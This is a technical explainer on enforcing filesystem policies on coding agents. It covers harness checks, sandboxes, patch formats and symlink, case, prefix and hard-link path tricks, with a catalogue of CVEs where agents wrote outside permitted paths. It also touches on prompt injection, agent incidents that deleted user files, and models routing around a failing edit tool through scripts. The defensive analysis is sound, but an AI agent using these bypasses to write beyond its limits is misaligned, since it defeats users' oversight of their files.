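# Enforcing filesystem policy on agents that act through diffs, patches and code edits

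## What is being enforced when a coding agent edits files?

A coding agent is a large language model connected to a program that lets it read, change and run software on a person's computer. The person describes a task, and the agent looks through the source files, edits some of them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Cursor from Anysphere. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) reports that such products have reached millions of users. The agent normally runs with the privileges of the person who started it, so it can delete any file that person can delete.

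A filesystem policy narrows this with path rules, each of which allows, denies or requires approval for reading or writing at certain paths. For example, a rule might allow writing only inside the current project. Applying these rules takes work because an agent's action rarely comes with a list of the files it will change. The action may be a patch (text that describes changes to one or more files), a call to an editing function, or a script, and the system enforcing the policy has to work out which files it affects.

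### From a request to the disk

Suppose a programmer named Ana keeps the code for an online shop in the directory `/home/ana/shop` and asks an agent to fix a rounding error in the shopping cart. She types the request into the harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls on her machine and applies the permission rules.

The harness first assembles a prompt. In Codex, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the prompt contains general instructions, tool definitions, a message about file permissions and writable folders, the current working directory, and finally the user's request. The model then produces text, either a message to Ana, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments in a structured format such as JSON.

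Nothing on the disk has changed yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness parses the call, compares it with the permission rules, may stop to ask Ana, and carries it out. It then appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model answers without a tool call. According to Bolin, a single turn can include hundreds of calls.

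A rule can therefore be enforced in two places: in the harness, between the tool call and its execution, and in the operating system, underneath whatever the harness has started. Telling the model in its prompt which folders are writable affects what it attempts but doesn't enforce the rule, because the model can disregard the instruction. Anthropic explicitly makes this distinction for Claude Code, where written instructions shape what the model attempts and only the harness enforces the permission rules.

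### Edit tools and shell tools

The information a harness receives about a call depends on the kind of tool. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small harness with a fairly typical set of tools. Its edit tool takes a path, the old text, the new text and an option to replace every occurrence. Its shell tool takes a command, a time limit and a working directory.

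With the edit tool, the fix to Ana's cart arrives as a call that has `src/cart.py` in a field of its own. The harness compares that path with the rules, opens the file, makes the replacement and writes the result. No other program takes part. (Some edit tools accept a whole patch instead. The paths then stand inside the patch, and the harness has to extract them before it can check anything.)

With the shell tool, the harness receives a string. The string may name `src/cart.py` openly, but it may also be just `make`, which runs whatever the project's build file contains, or the name of a Python script the agent wrote a minute earlier. The harness starts a process, and that process and any others it starts send their requests to open and write files directly to the operating system, bypassing the harness. A guide from the University of Vermont describes these as two routes to the same files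 and warns that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

This distinction is slightly less clear in current products. By November 2026, Anthropic applied Claude Code's deny rules for paths to file commands that the harness recognises in a shell string, such as `cat`, `sed` and `tee`, and to the targets of redirections (the `>` that sends a command's output into a file). The rules still did not apply to a Python or Node script that opens files itself. The harness can enforce a path rule only if it can find the path in what it receives, which is always possible with an edit tool but only sometimes with a shell tool.

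Taking the shell away is impractical because edit tools offer a fixed set of operations, and an agent also needs compilers, test runners and version control. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) observes that some agents use little more than a shell. Fan and colleagues compared the full set of tools with a shell-only interface across four models. The separate file tools helped models that were weak at shell commands, but the stronger models worked about as well with the shell alone and at substantially lower cost. If that pattern holds, better models will do more of their work through the shell, where the harness has the least information about what they are doing. The shell-only setting also removed some protection, since the file tools blocked edits to any file that the model had not first read.

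### How the system finds a file

A path rule applies to names, but a write changes a stored file, so enforcing the rule on a Unix-like system such as Linux depends on how names map to files.

According to the Linux man page *inode(7)*, each file has an inode that contains metadata about the file. Each inode has a number, and a directory is essentially a table that pairs names with inode numbers. The name `cart.py` is therefore stored in the directory `src`, not in the file itself.

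Linux resolves a path one component at a time, as described in the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*. It starts at the root directory if the path begins with a slash, and otherwise at the running process's current working directory. A process inherits this directory from its parent and can change it at any time, so `src/cart.py` means `/home/ana/shop/src/cart.py` only while the process using it is working in `/home/ana/shop`. The component `..` refers to the parent directory.

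A symbolic link, or symlink, is a directory entry that holds another path. When the walk reaches one, the system resolves the stored path and continues from there. Linux follows at most 40 links while resolving a path. Suppose Ana's project contains a symlink `logs` that points to `/var/log/shop`. A program that writes to `logs/today.txt` then writes outside the project, although the path looks like one inside it. If the link is the last component of the path, some system calls act on the link itself and others on the file it points to.

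The canonical path is the path left after resolving `..`, symlinks and similar indirections, here `/var/log/shop/today.txt`. A careful checker compares canonical paths with the rules. The harness that Fan and colleagues built does this with a guard that resolves each path and rejects any that leads outside the project, including through a symlink.

Hard links are more awkward. A hard link is a second directory entry with the same inode number, so one stored file has two names. The Linux man-pages' *link(2)* states that "it is impossible to tell which name was the 'original'". If `/home/ana/shop/notes.txt` and `/home/ana/notes.txt` are hard links to one file, both paths are already canonical, and resolving one does not reveal the other. Writing to either path changes the contents at both. The only natural limit is that hard links cannot cross filesystems.

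### One project, three sets

The examples from here on use Ana's policy, which lets the agent write anywhere in `/home/ana/shop` except `.git` and `.env`, and nowhere outside it. The `.git` directory contains the project's history and the settings of Git, the version control program. The `.env` file, by convention, contains passwords and keys. The policy covers only writing, so it doesn't determine whether the agent may read `.env`.

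Coding agents edit files under an ordinary filesystem policy. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which documents a beta feature of Codex, describes a built-in workspace profile that makes the project writable but keeps `.git` and Codex's own settings directory read-only. The profile also lets commands write to the system's temporary directories unless the user turns that off. A user can add a line that denies read and write access to every `.env` file.

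Let A be the permitted set, which contains every file that the policy allows the agent to write:

A = everything under `/home/ana/shop`, minus `.git` and all that is in it, minus `.env`.

Even set A depends on the harness as well as the rules, so the same rules can produce different sets. Suppose one rule denies a folder and another allows a subfolder of it. In Codex, the more specific rule wins, so the subfolder is writable. In Claude Code, deny rules come first and an allow rule cannot make an exception to them, so the subfolder stays denied.

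The actual write set W of a single action, such as one tool call, contains the files that the action creates, changes, renames or deletes when it runs. A renamed file counts under both its old and new paths, and a file with two hard links counts under both names. The policy holds for the action exactly when every file in W is also in A (W ⊆ A).

The trouble is that W becomes known only by running the action. A checker that has to decide beforehand works with a substitute, the computed write set Ŵ (read "W-hat"): the files that it concludes the action may write. It accepts the action only when Ŵ ⊆ A. Whether this enforces the policy depends on how Ŵ relates to W. A checker is sound if its computed write set always contains the actual one, so that W ⊆ Ŵ for every action. For a sound checker and an accepted action,

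W ⊆ Ŵ and Ŵ ⊆ A, therefore W ⊆ A.

The only difficult part of this one-line proof is satisfying its first premise. W depends on the state of the disk as well as on the action, so "always" has to cover whatever symlinks, working directory and scripts are in place when the action runs. If a checker misses even one file that the action writes, the conclusion no longer follows. For example, if a script changes `src/cart.py` and `.env` but the checker finds only the first, then Ŵ lies inside A, the checker accepts the action, and the script overwrites Ana's keys.

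A useful checker must be precise as well as sound, meaning that Ŵ contains little beyond W. A checker that returns "any file" for every edit is sound, because every W is a subset of all files. But the set of all files is never a subset of A, so this checker rejects every edit, even a corrected comma in `src/cart.py`.

How precise Ŵ must be depends on A, because an overestimate matters only when it includes paths outside A. Suppose a command writes to one file under `src`, and all of `src` is permitted. If a checker concludes that the command may write anywhere under `src`, Ŵ is far too large, but the command is still allowed. If it concludes "anywhere under `/home/ana/shop`", it has to reject the command, because that includes `.git`, which is outside A. The result is a rejected action that would have been harmless or, more often in practice, another question to the user. Users who face too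 many such questions start to approve everything, or they switch the questions off altogether, which they call "YOLO mode".

### Mistaken models and injected text

One reason an agent might attempt a forbidden write is that the model makes a mistake. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of file misuse by agents. In one, a model that had permission to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code. In another, a model tried to remove a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell reads an unescaped tilde as that directory.

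The other cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the agent will read, such as a project file, a bug report or a web page, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. This can happen even when the model is otherwise working correctly.

The condition W ⊆ A does not depend on intentions, so a sound checker gives the same guarantee against mistakes and attacks. An unsound checker that overlooks one unusual kind of write in a thousand may do well for months against mistakes, but an attacker who knows of the gap can aim every attempt at it, so the low miss rate then gives very little protection.

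### Three guardrails in six harnesses

Harnesses rely on three kinds of protection. Path rules on edit tools are the most direct, because the harness receives the path in the call and writes the file itself. For these tools, Ŵ is little more than that path, properly resolved.

Filters on command strings apply to the shell tool. The harness matches the text of a command against patterns, and a match allows the command, denies it or prompts the user. Most of these filters classify commands by their text without computing a write set. As Zhong and colleagues point out, different commands can have the same effect, and a command's effect can vary with its arguments and environment. Anthropic acknowledges that a deny or ask rule for its own shell tool "isn't a security boundary around the program".

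The remaining kind is a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a process, whatever code the process runs. It doesn't need Ŵ, because the system refuses a forbidden write when a process attempts it. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the limits in Codex also apply to the programs that a command starts, including Git, package managers and test runners. However, legitimate commands fail when they need files outside the limits. A sandbox also can't protect Ana from a bad edit to `src/cart.py`, because that file is in A.

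Zhong and colleagues compared these guardrails in six harnesses. The table reflects the product pages they retrieved between 27 March and 1 April 2026.

| Harness | Edit tools inside the project | Edit tools outside it | User's own rules for edit tools | Built-in command filter | Sandbox for the shell tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | Per path and tool | About 150 rules | Optional |
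| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask to read, deny writing | None | 120 rules | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | Per path and tool | 10 rules | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Deny | Per tool only | 75 rules | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | Best-effort blocklist | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Deny | None | 122 rules | Optional |

Ana would have had trouble with most of the rows in the table. Her exceptions for `.git` and `.env` require path-specific rules for the edit tools, which only Claude Code and OpenCode let users write. Cursor had a blocklist but did not firmly guarantee that it would work. OpenCode had no sandbox to back up its rules, so a script run through the shell tool could still write to `.env`. Codex and Cursor had a sandbox on by default, but "with fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the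 harness offers to run it again outside. Whether the policy is enforced then depends on Ana's answer to a prompt that shows her the command but not the files it will change.

Some of these entries are out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI documented permission profiles that let Codex users set path rules for sandboxed commands, which makes Ana's policy feasible there. By then, Codex on Linux used the bubblewrap tool with the kernel's seccomp filter and kept Landlock, the mechanism listed in the comparison, as a fallback.

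## Which files does a patch say it will change?

A patch is easier to check than a script because it lists the files it changes. The checker extracts each path from the text, turns it into an absolute path and compares it with the policy. But the common formats put paths in different places, and some record changes in lines a simple checker would skip.

### Unified diffs

Most version control programs print changes as a unified diff. This one replaces a single line in Ana's shop:

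```
--- a/src/cart.py
+++ b/src/cart.py
@@ -1 +1 @@
-from money import to_cents
+from rounding import to_cents
```

The `---` line names the old file and the `+++` line names the new one. The `@@` line opens a hunk, a block of neighbouring changes, and gives its position in the file. Below it, a minus marks a line to remove and a plus marks a line to add. `/dev/null` (a Unix device that is always empty) replaces the old name if the patch creates a file, and the new name if it deletes one. The checker needs `/dev/null` to recognise creations and deletions, but should not add it to Ŵ.

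Ana's project has no directories called `a` and `b`. Git adds these prefixes to distinguish the old and new versions of a file, and the program that applies the patch strips some number of leading path components. Stripping one gives `src/cart.py`, and stripping none gives `a/src/cart.py`. GNU patch, the usual Unix program for applying diffs, keeps only `cart.py` from an ordinary diff unless the caller gives a number. The same header can therefore mean three different paths, depending on a setting that isn't in the patch.

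The old and new names can also differ, for example when someone compares a backup copy with the current file. GNU patch then chooses a name by rules that depend partly on which files exist. These rules have changed more than once, according to an old GNU patch change log. A checker that can't reproduce the installed version's rules can put every candidate name in Ŵ, which is sound but slightly less precise.

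Ŵ should include the reject and backup files that GNU patch can write, even though the diff doesn't name them. When patch can't apply a hunk, it saves the hunk in a reject file, which has the target's name with `.rej` added. It may also keep the original as a backup ending in `.orig`.

A name in a header is only text, so it can start with a slash or contain `..`. GNU patch 2.6.1 and earlier accepted such names, which let a malicious diff create or overwrite files outside the working directory. Red Hat lists the flaw as *CVE-2010-4651*, its number in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Version 2.7 fixed it by ignoring destination names that are absolute or contain `..`, according to release notes quoted in Red Hat's bug tracker.

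### Git's extended headers

Git starts each file's changes with a `diff --git` line and can add header lines for changes that a plain unified diff can't express. A rename that leaves the contents alone looks like this:

```
diff --git a/src/test_cart.py b/tests/test_cart.py
similarity index 100%
rename from src/test_cart.py
rename to tests/test_cart.py
```

A Git patch that renames a file without changing its contents has no `---` and `+++` lines, so a checker that reads only those lines finds no files. The names after `rename from` and `rename to` also lack the `a/` and `b/` prefixes, so the checker must strip one fewer path component from them than from the names in the other headers.

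A copy has `copy from` and `copy to` lines and writes only to the `copy to` path. A mode change, such as making a script executable, may have only `old mode` and `new mode` lines after the `diff --git` line, which is then the only line that contains the path. Git puts file names with unusual characters in quotation marks and replaces those characters with escape codes, which the checker has to decode before it compares paths.

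Git represents a symbolic link as a small file with mode 120000 whose content is the path the link points to. A patch can therefore create a link by adding what looks like a one-line text file. A checker that ignores the mode will put the right path in Ŵ but won't detect that later paths may now lead through a link.

### Formats made for models

Search-and-replace edits, such as those made by Fan and colleagues' edit tool, are the easiest to check because each call has a single path field. Replacing every occurrence changes more lines in that file but no other files.

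Codex has its own format, `apply_patch`, which can change many files at once. In the grammar that OpenAI published with the source code, the changes to each file start with `*** Add File:`, `*** Update File:` or `*** Delete File:`, followed by the file name. An update can have a `*** Move to:` line directly below its header. File names have no prefixes to strip. Hunks have no line numbers, so the program finds the right place by matching the text. The grammar has no way to state a file's mode, so a patch can't create a symbolic link.

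OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, a guide for developers who build their own harness, describes a version in which each call creates, updates or deletes one file. The guide lists no move operation, so a rename takes a create and a delete. The operation type and path arrive in separate fields outside the diff, so the checker no longer has to search the patch for paths, but the harness still has to validate them. OpenAI tells developers to prevent directory traversal (using `..` or similar to leave a directory) and to "restrict edits to allowed directories".

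### A patch to Ana's project

Suppose the agent fixes Ana's rounding error by applying the following patch in `/home/ana/shop`. The patch replaces an old helper file, corrects the import in the cart, and moves a test into its own directory while updating the expected price.

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Add File: src/rounding.py
+from decimal import Decimal, ROUND_HALF_UP
+def to_cents(amount):
+    return Decimal(amount).quantize(Decimal("0.01"), ROUND_HALF_UP)
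*** Update File: src/cart.py
@@
-from money import to_cents
+from rounding import to_cents
*** Update File: src/test_cart.py
*** Move to: tests/test_cart.py
@@
-    assert total(prices) == Decimal("2.67")
+    assert total(prices) == Decimal("2.68")
*** Delete File: src/money.py
*** End Patch
```

The checker joins each name to the working directory and obtains this computed write set:

| Operation | Path in Ŵ | Effect |
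|---|---|---|
| Add | `/home/ana/shop/src/rounding.py` | Creates the file |
| Update | `/home/ana/shop/src/cart.py` | Changes its contents |
| Move, old path | `/home/ana/shop/src/test_cart.py` | Removes the file from here |
| Move, new path | `/home/ana/shop/tests/test_cart.py` | Creates or overwrites the file here |
| Delete | `/home/ana/shop/src/money.py` | Deletes the file |

The patch changes four files, but Ŵ contains five paths because the move adds both its source and its destination. All five are in A, so the checker accepts the patch. The checker needs both paths of a move because either could violate the policy. If the destination were `.env`, the patch would overwrite Ana's keys, and a checker that read only the `Update File` line would miss this. If the source were in `.git`, the patch would remove a file from a directory that the agent may not change.

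The actual write set W may be smaller than Ŵ. If the old line in `src/cart.py` doesn't match, the program can't make that change, so it may abandon the whole patch or apply the rest. OpenAI's guide leaves this choice to the developer. W ⊆ Ŵ holds either way, but a half-applied patch can leave the project broken.

Codex also lists the files it has changed. In one of OpenAI's tests, a successful update prints the letter M (for "modified") next to `source.txt`. The model can use this list to continue its work, but Codex prints it after writing the files, so it can't be used to enforce policy on that write.

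### When two parsers read one patch

The table is correct only if the checker parses the patch in exactly the same way as the program that applies it. Otherwise, the checker may approve one set of paths while the program writes to another.

Models make such differences more likely because they don't always follow the format, and developers respond by making their parsers more tolerant. The comments on Codex's grammar already allowed whitespace around the markers. In June 2025, OpenAI added a lenient mode because GPT-4.1 often made one predictable error when calling `apply_patch`, and in January 2026 it made Codex accept extra spaces around the lines that begin and end a patch. The developers made callers request the lenient mode explicitly so that it wouldn't become an unofficial standard that a separate `apply_patch` program might not understand. A strict checker in front of a lenient program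 is safe as long as it rejects whatever it can't parse instead of letting it through as harmless.

The two also have to agree on the directory from which relative paths start. In May 2025, OpenAI merged a fix for Codex sessions that worked in a different directory from the one where the user had launched the program. Codex had been reading a file such as `readme` in the launch directory, applying the patch to that text, and writing the result over the `readme` in the session's directory. Some models responded to the confusing errors by using the shell tool to make the edit with Python or JavaScript instead. Until November 2025, a similar bug could make Codex resolve the destination of a move in the main repository when the patch ran in a worktree (an additional checkout of the same project).

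Even a single program can check one path and write to another. *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a flaw from November 2026 in how Git handled its index, the list of files it tracks. Git truncated the number that stored a path's length, so it could check a very long path under its full name and then write it under a shorter one. As a result, a malicious repository could run code on the machine of someone who cloned it with its submodules, the other repositories it includes. The fix for this flaw (CVE-2026-111760) rejects such paths before truncation. The same release corrected a size limit for binary patches (CVE-2026-114469). Git had applied the limit only to the patch as supplied, though the patch could grow far beyond it when decoded. That mistake could cause a crash but not a misplaced write.

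The best remedy is to parse the patch once and use the result for both the check and the write. Codex originally parsed each patch, computed the file's new contents, turned them into a unified diff and passed this to the system's `patch` program, which had to parse it again. From April 2025, Codex wrote the computed contents to the file itself. OpenAI said the change was meant to make installation easier, but it also eliminated the second parser. A week later, the developers added a data structure that can contain only absolute paths, so the code that receives it doesn't have to guess the working directory.

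When another harness can't share Codex's code, its agreement with Codex depends on testing. In December 2025, OpenAI added end-to-end test cases, partly to compare how its implementation and others behave. Its prompting guide for GPT-5.3-Codex also advises developers to use OpenAI's `apply_patch` implementation, though its stated reason is the model's performance.

### When one change affects the next

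A patch is a sequence of operations, and each acts on the disk as the previous ones left it. Call the operations o₁ to oₙ. Let s₀ be the state of the disk before the patch and sᵢ its state after operation i. If w(o, s) is the set of files that operation o writes when the disk is in state s, the correct computed write set is

Ŵ = w(o₁, s₀) ∪ w(o₂, s₁) ∪ … ∪ w(oₙ, sₙ₋₁).

A checker that reads the disk only once, before the patch runs, uses s₀ in every term. This makes no difference for Ana's patch, since moving one ordinary file doesn't change how the other paths resolve. But a patch that adds or removes a symbolic link can change the canonical path of a file it writes later, and Ŵ may then be too large or too small.

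The harmless error can occur with the link `logs` in Ana's project, which points to `/var/log/shop`. A Git patch might delete this link and then create `logs/today.txt`. By the time it creates the file, `logs` is an ordinary directory, so both changes stay inside the project. A checker that resolves the path in s₀ gets `/var/log/shop/today.txt` and needlessly rejects the patch. Git's *apply*, an early commit to Git's patch program, describes a false alarm of this kind. A patch replaced a link with a directory of real files, and Git refused to apply it because those files seemed to exist already.

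Ŵ is too small when a patch creates a link and the checker ignores it. GNU patch had this problem first. According to Canonical's *CVE-2015-1196* (2015), version 2.7 added support for Git-format patches, which can create links. The *CVE-2015-1196* entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database states that version 2.7.1 let a patch file write to arbitrary files through a link. The rule against absolute names and `..` couldn't prevent this because it examined only the text of a path. According to GNU patch's *NEWS*, the fix stopped the program from following symbolic links to the files it read or wrote.

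This took several attempts. Canonical's record lists a "fix for the fix", and openSUSE's packaging log mentions a security fix to `patch` that wrongly forbade legitimate relative links. The change also missed some code that opened files, and NVD's *CVE-2019-13636* records that versions up to 2.7.6 still mishandled links in certain cases other than input files. *Don't follow symlinks unless --follow-symlinks is given* (Gruenbacher, 2019) made `patch` open its other files, too, with a flag that stops the operating system from following links. Users can restore the old behavior with `--follow-symlinks`, which also covers output files as of version 2.8, according to GNU patch's *News*.

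Hamano (2015) added a rule to `git apply` that rejects a patch, before anything is written, if it touches a file whose path passes through a symbolic link. Git tracks a link as a link, so a valid patch can contain such a path only if it first removes the link to make room for a directory.

Eight years later, GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced* (2023) disclosed that this check failed when the patch itself created the link. Applying a malicious patch could therefore overwrite files outside the project. NVD's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2023-23946*, lists 2.39.2 as the newest of the corrected versions. Steinhardt's *apply*, the commit with the fix, dates the flaw back to at least version 2.9.0.

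Steinhardt kept the check at the start and repeated it just before Git creates each file, when all earlier changes are already on the disk. In the notation above, the repeated check for operation i runs against sᵢ₋₁. A failure in the early check leaves the project untouched, but by the time a late check fails, Git has already applied part of the patch. Steinhardt wrote that the early check should ideally predict the links too, and that Git has the information it needs to do so. He considered the repeated check a reasonable first step for a fix that had to be prepared in secret.

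GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced* (2023), an April notice with the same title, describes a route that the new protection missed. When a user asked Git to save rejected hunks in `.rej` files, Git wrote those files without the protection, so a malicious patch could again write outside the project. NVD's *CVE-2023-25652* adds that the attacker controlled only the part of the contents that came from the rejected hunks. Git 2.40.1 and updates to older versions fixed this. GNU patch in 2015 and Git in 2023 had both secured the main way of writing a file but left another one open. A checker's Ŵ therefore has to cover reject files and backups, along with any links that affect where they end up.

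### Patches inside commands and scripts

If the model sends a patch through the shell tool, the surrounding command also affects which files change. A preceding `cd` changes the starting directory, and GNU patch accepts a target file as an argument, which takes precedence over the names in the patch. According to openSUSE, GNU patch has not verified since version 2.7.6 that a target given this way is inside the working directory. Andreas (2017), a developer answering a bug report on the project's mailing list, agreed with the user that such names pose no security risk and that only names from the patch need the check. That is sensible when a person types the command and a stranger wrote the patch, but an agent writes both, so its harness has to check both.

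Codex had a related problem because `apply_patch` was not a real program at first. The harness looked for the word at the start of a shell command, extracted the patch and made the changes itself. OpenAI's commit log shows that the developers had to handle many ways of writing the call. Models put the patch in a heredoc, a shell notation for passing a block of text to a command. They misspelled the name as `applypatch`, changed directory first, or used PowerShell on Windows. Sometimes they left out the name and sent the bare patch as a command. The shell then tried to execute it and occasionally created files named `,` or `{`. In September 2025, the developers made Codex detect this mistake and return an error to the model.

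Parsing the command didn't help when a model wrote a Python script that called `apply_patch` and then ran the script. Codex received only the command that started Python, and the script failed because it couldn't find a program named `apply_patch`. OpenAI added one in August 2025. While Codex runs, it keeps a temporary directory with an entry called `apply_patch` and makes this the first directory the system searches for programs. On Unix-like systems, the entry is a symbolic link to Codex, which acts as the patch program when started under that name. On Windows, the entry is a batch file that starts Codex with a special option. Because the harness and the patch program are both Codex, they can use the same parser.

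Scripts that call `apply_patch` now work, but the harness still doesn't receive their patches in advance, so only the sandbox can limit which files these patches change. Codex began running direct shell calls to `apply_patch` in the sandbox in July 2025. In August 2025, OpenAI also introduced `apply_patch` as a separate tool, which gives the harness the patch as an argument, so the harness doesn't have to find it in a shell command.

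## When does a path lead to a different file from the one it names?

Extracting the right paths from an edit is only part of the check, because the text of a path doesn't determine which file the system opens. This is true even if nothing on the disk changes between the check and the write, the simplest case and the one to settle before races.

### Names and objects

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, distinguishes the name that a check inspects from the object that an operation affects. For a file operation, the name is the path as text, and the object is the stored file that the operating system opens. Commey finds the same gap in other parts of a harness. For example, a filter may approve the text of a command, although the program's options decide what it does. In many published exploits against coding agents, a check approves a name and a later step maps that name to a different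 object. Commey proposes identifying the object first, applying the policy to it, and then using only that object.

Misleading paths have been a filesystem security problem for decades. Agents make the problem worse because they can create links, and injected instructions can lead them to do so.

Commey tested several defences on a Mac. A typical allowlist, which accepted only relative paths without `..` and didn't resolve them, failed against 11 of 15 filesystem attacks. Adding a sandbox for commands reduced this to 7. None of the 15 succeeded against Commey's own system, which resolves every path before deciding, although it held 5 for a person to review. Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence, and some of the 15 involve Git's settings more than misleading paths, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real attacks would succeed.

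The table shows how such gaps could arise in Ana's project. The project already contains the link `logs`, which points to `/var/log/shop`, and `notes.txt`, a hard link to a file that also has a name outside the project. Suppose it also contains a link `sample.cfg` to `.env`, a link `export.csv` to a file, not yet created, in Ana's home directory, and a directory `data` where the system has mounted `/srv/prices`. Every path in the table passes a naive text comparison but leads to a file that Ana's policy protects.

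| Source of error | Path in the edit | Why the text passes | What the system opens | Check that repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `..` | `src/../../notes.txt` | It starts in `src` | `/home/ana/notes.txt` | Resolve the path before comparing |
| Absolute path | `/home/ana/notes.txt` | The checker puts the project directory in front | `/home/ana/notes.txt` | Treat a leading slash as the system does |
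| String prefix | `/home/ana/shop-old/cart.py` | It starts with `/home/ana/shop` | A file in another project | Compare whole components |
| Letter case | `.ENV` | It differs from `.env` | `.env`, if the filesystem ignores case | Ignore case in deny rules |
| Link to a file | `sample.cfg` | No rule mentions it | `.env` | Compare the canonical path with every rule |
| Link to a directory | `logs/today.txt` | It is relative and has no `..` | `/var/log/shop/today.txt` | Resolve every component |
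| Missing file | `export.csv` | It looks like a new file in the project | A new file in `/home/ana` | Resolve the link even if its target is missing |
| Mount | `data/today.csv` | It is inside the project | `/srv/prices/today.csv` | Consult the list of mounts |
| Hard link | `notes.txt` | It is inside the project | The file also named `/home/ana/notes.txt` | Inspect the link count |

### Dots, slashes and prefixes

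Programs often simplify a path by deleting each `..` together with the component before it. This is reliable only if the deleted component isn't a symbolic link. For example, a program working in `/home/ana/shop` would simplify `logs/../notes.txt` to `/home/ana/shop/notes.txt`. But if `logs` is a link to `/var/log/shop`, Linux follows it, goes up to `/var/log`, and opens `/var/log/notes.txt`. A checker can avoid this error by processing links and `..` together, from left to right. It can also reject every path that contains `..`, but this blocks some harmless paths, such as `src/../README.md`.

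A checker that puts `/home/ana/shop` in front of every path, even an absolute one, will treat `/home/ana/notes.txt` as a file inside the project. Harnesses can also add their own path conventions. For instance, a tilde stands for the home directory only in programs that expand it, so the check has to come after the expansion. GitLab's *GHSA-27cr-4p5m-74rj* (2026) records a similar mismatch in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, where absolute paths prefixed with `@` got past the boundary check in some tools.

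A rule's path can be just as misleading. In Claude Code, a rule's path with one leading slash starts at a directory that depends on which settings file contains the rule. A path from the root of the filesystem needs two leading slashes, so if Ana wrote a deny rule for `/home/ana/shop/.env` with only one, it wouldn't protect her keys.

Some harnesses had no effective check on these paths. OSV's vulnerability entry *CVE-2026-32060* (2026) records that OpenClaw's `apply_patch` tool could write or delete files outside the workspace if a patch contained `..` or an absolute path. *AI SAST Finding* (Kennedy, 2026) traces the flaw to a function that checked whether the path stayed inside the sandbox directory only if the user had configured one. Otherwise, the function resolved the path and passed it unchecked to the code that wrote files. Version 2026.2.14 added the missing check and a setting,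 on by default, that confines `apply_patch` to the workspace.

Eclipse Theia, an open-source framework for building code editors, had a similar flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-82217* (2026), its agent's file-changing tools resolved relative, absolute and tilde paths without checking that they stayed in the workspace. The flaw affected versions from 1.73.0 until the fix in 1.75.0. According to the bug report by zenniskayy (2026), in *[Eclipse Theia] Remote Code Execution via AI Agent-Mode workspace-escape file write*, Theia already had code to confine paths to the workspace, but the writing tools didn't call it. The report recommends also checking paths at the point where Theia writes or deletes a file, which would cover any future tool whose developers forget to check.

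A checker can resolve a path correctly and still wrongly accept it if it compares only the opening characters. The canonical path `/home/ana/shop-old/cart.py` starts with `/home/ana/shop`, but it belongs to another project. NVD's *CVE-2025-54794* attributes a Claude Code flaw to this kind of prefix matching. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.2.111. OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) records the same mistake in Filesystem, a reference server for the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools), fixed in versions 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01. A correct comparison accepts only `/home/ana/shop` itself or a path that starts with `/home/ana/shop/`, including the final slash.

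### Letter case and other spellings

Linux filesystems usually treat `.env` and `.ENV` as different files, but the default macOS filesystem treats them as one. Cursor requires approval for changes to certain sensitive files, such as its own settings. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) reports that Cursor 1.6.23 and earlier used case-sensitive matching for the names of these files. On a filesystem that ignores case, prompt injection could therefore lead to changes in a protected file. Cursor fixed this in version 1.7. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64108* (2025), published a month later, describes a related problem with the alternative spellings that NTFS, the usual Windows filesystem, accepts for a path. Cursor fixed that problem in version 2.0.

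On macOS, resolving a path corrects its capitalization only if the file already exists. Commey notes that the standard function returns the spelling stored on the disk, so `.ENV` becomes `.env`, but a new file has no stored spelling. Suppose Ana hasn't created `.env`, and the agent creates `.ENV`. When the shop later opens `.env`, it will get the agent's file if the filesystem ignores case. Commey found this mistake in his own system, where the rules missed a new settings file for a code editor because its directory name was in capitals. The system now ignores case when it compares paths with rules.

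Ignoring case is safe for deny rules, since the worst outcome is an unnecessary refusal. It is less safe for allow rules on a case-sensitive filesystem, because a rule that allows `src` would also allow a separate directory called `SRC`.

### Symbolic links

A text comparison can't detect a symbolic link, because a link's name looks like any other name. As lecture slides from UT Austin state, "A schema validates a string, not where the string resolves." Fan and colleagues' harness rejects any path that resolves outside the project, and the slides recommend the same kind of guard.

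That test catches `logs/today.txt` but not `sample.cfg`, because the canonical path of `sample.cfg` is `/home/ana/shop/.env`, which is inside the project. The checker has to compare the canonical path with all the rules, including exceptions for individual files.

Claude Code twice failed to apply deny rules to the targets of symbolic links. OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025), which covers CVE-2025-59829, records that Claude Code could access a denied file if it had access to a symbolic link to that file. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.120. Four months later, the CVE Program's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-25724, described another failure that let Claude Code read a denied file through a link. Anthropic fixed that one in version 2.1.7. Both records rate the severity as low (2.3 out of 10).

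Claude Code now checks its rules against two paths, the one in the request and the one it resolves to. According to Anthropic, an allow rule takes effect only if both paths match, while a deny rule takes effect if either does. A link in an allowed directory therefore doesn't give the agent access to a denied file. The deny rule can also block a harmless write, for instance when a link in a denied directory points to an allowed file.

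The edit tools are even stricter. If the last component of the requested path is a symbolic link, they refuse to write and direct the model to the link's target. The model then has to make a new request that names the real file, which the harness can check and show to the user. A link earlier in the path doesn't cause an automatic refusal, but if it leads outside the working directories, the mode that normally accepts edits automatically won't do so for that write.

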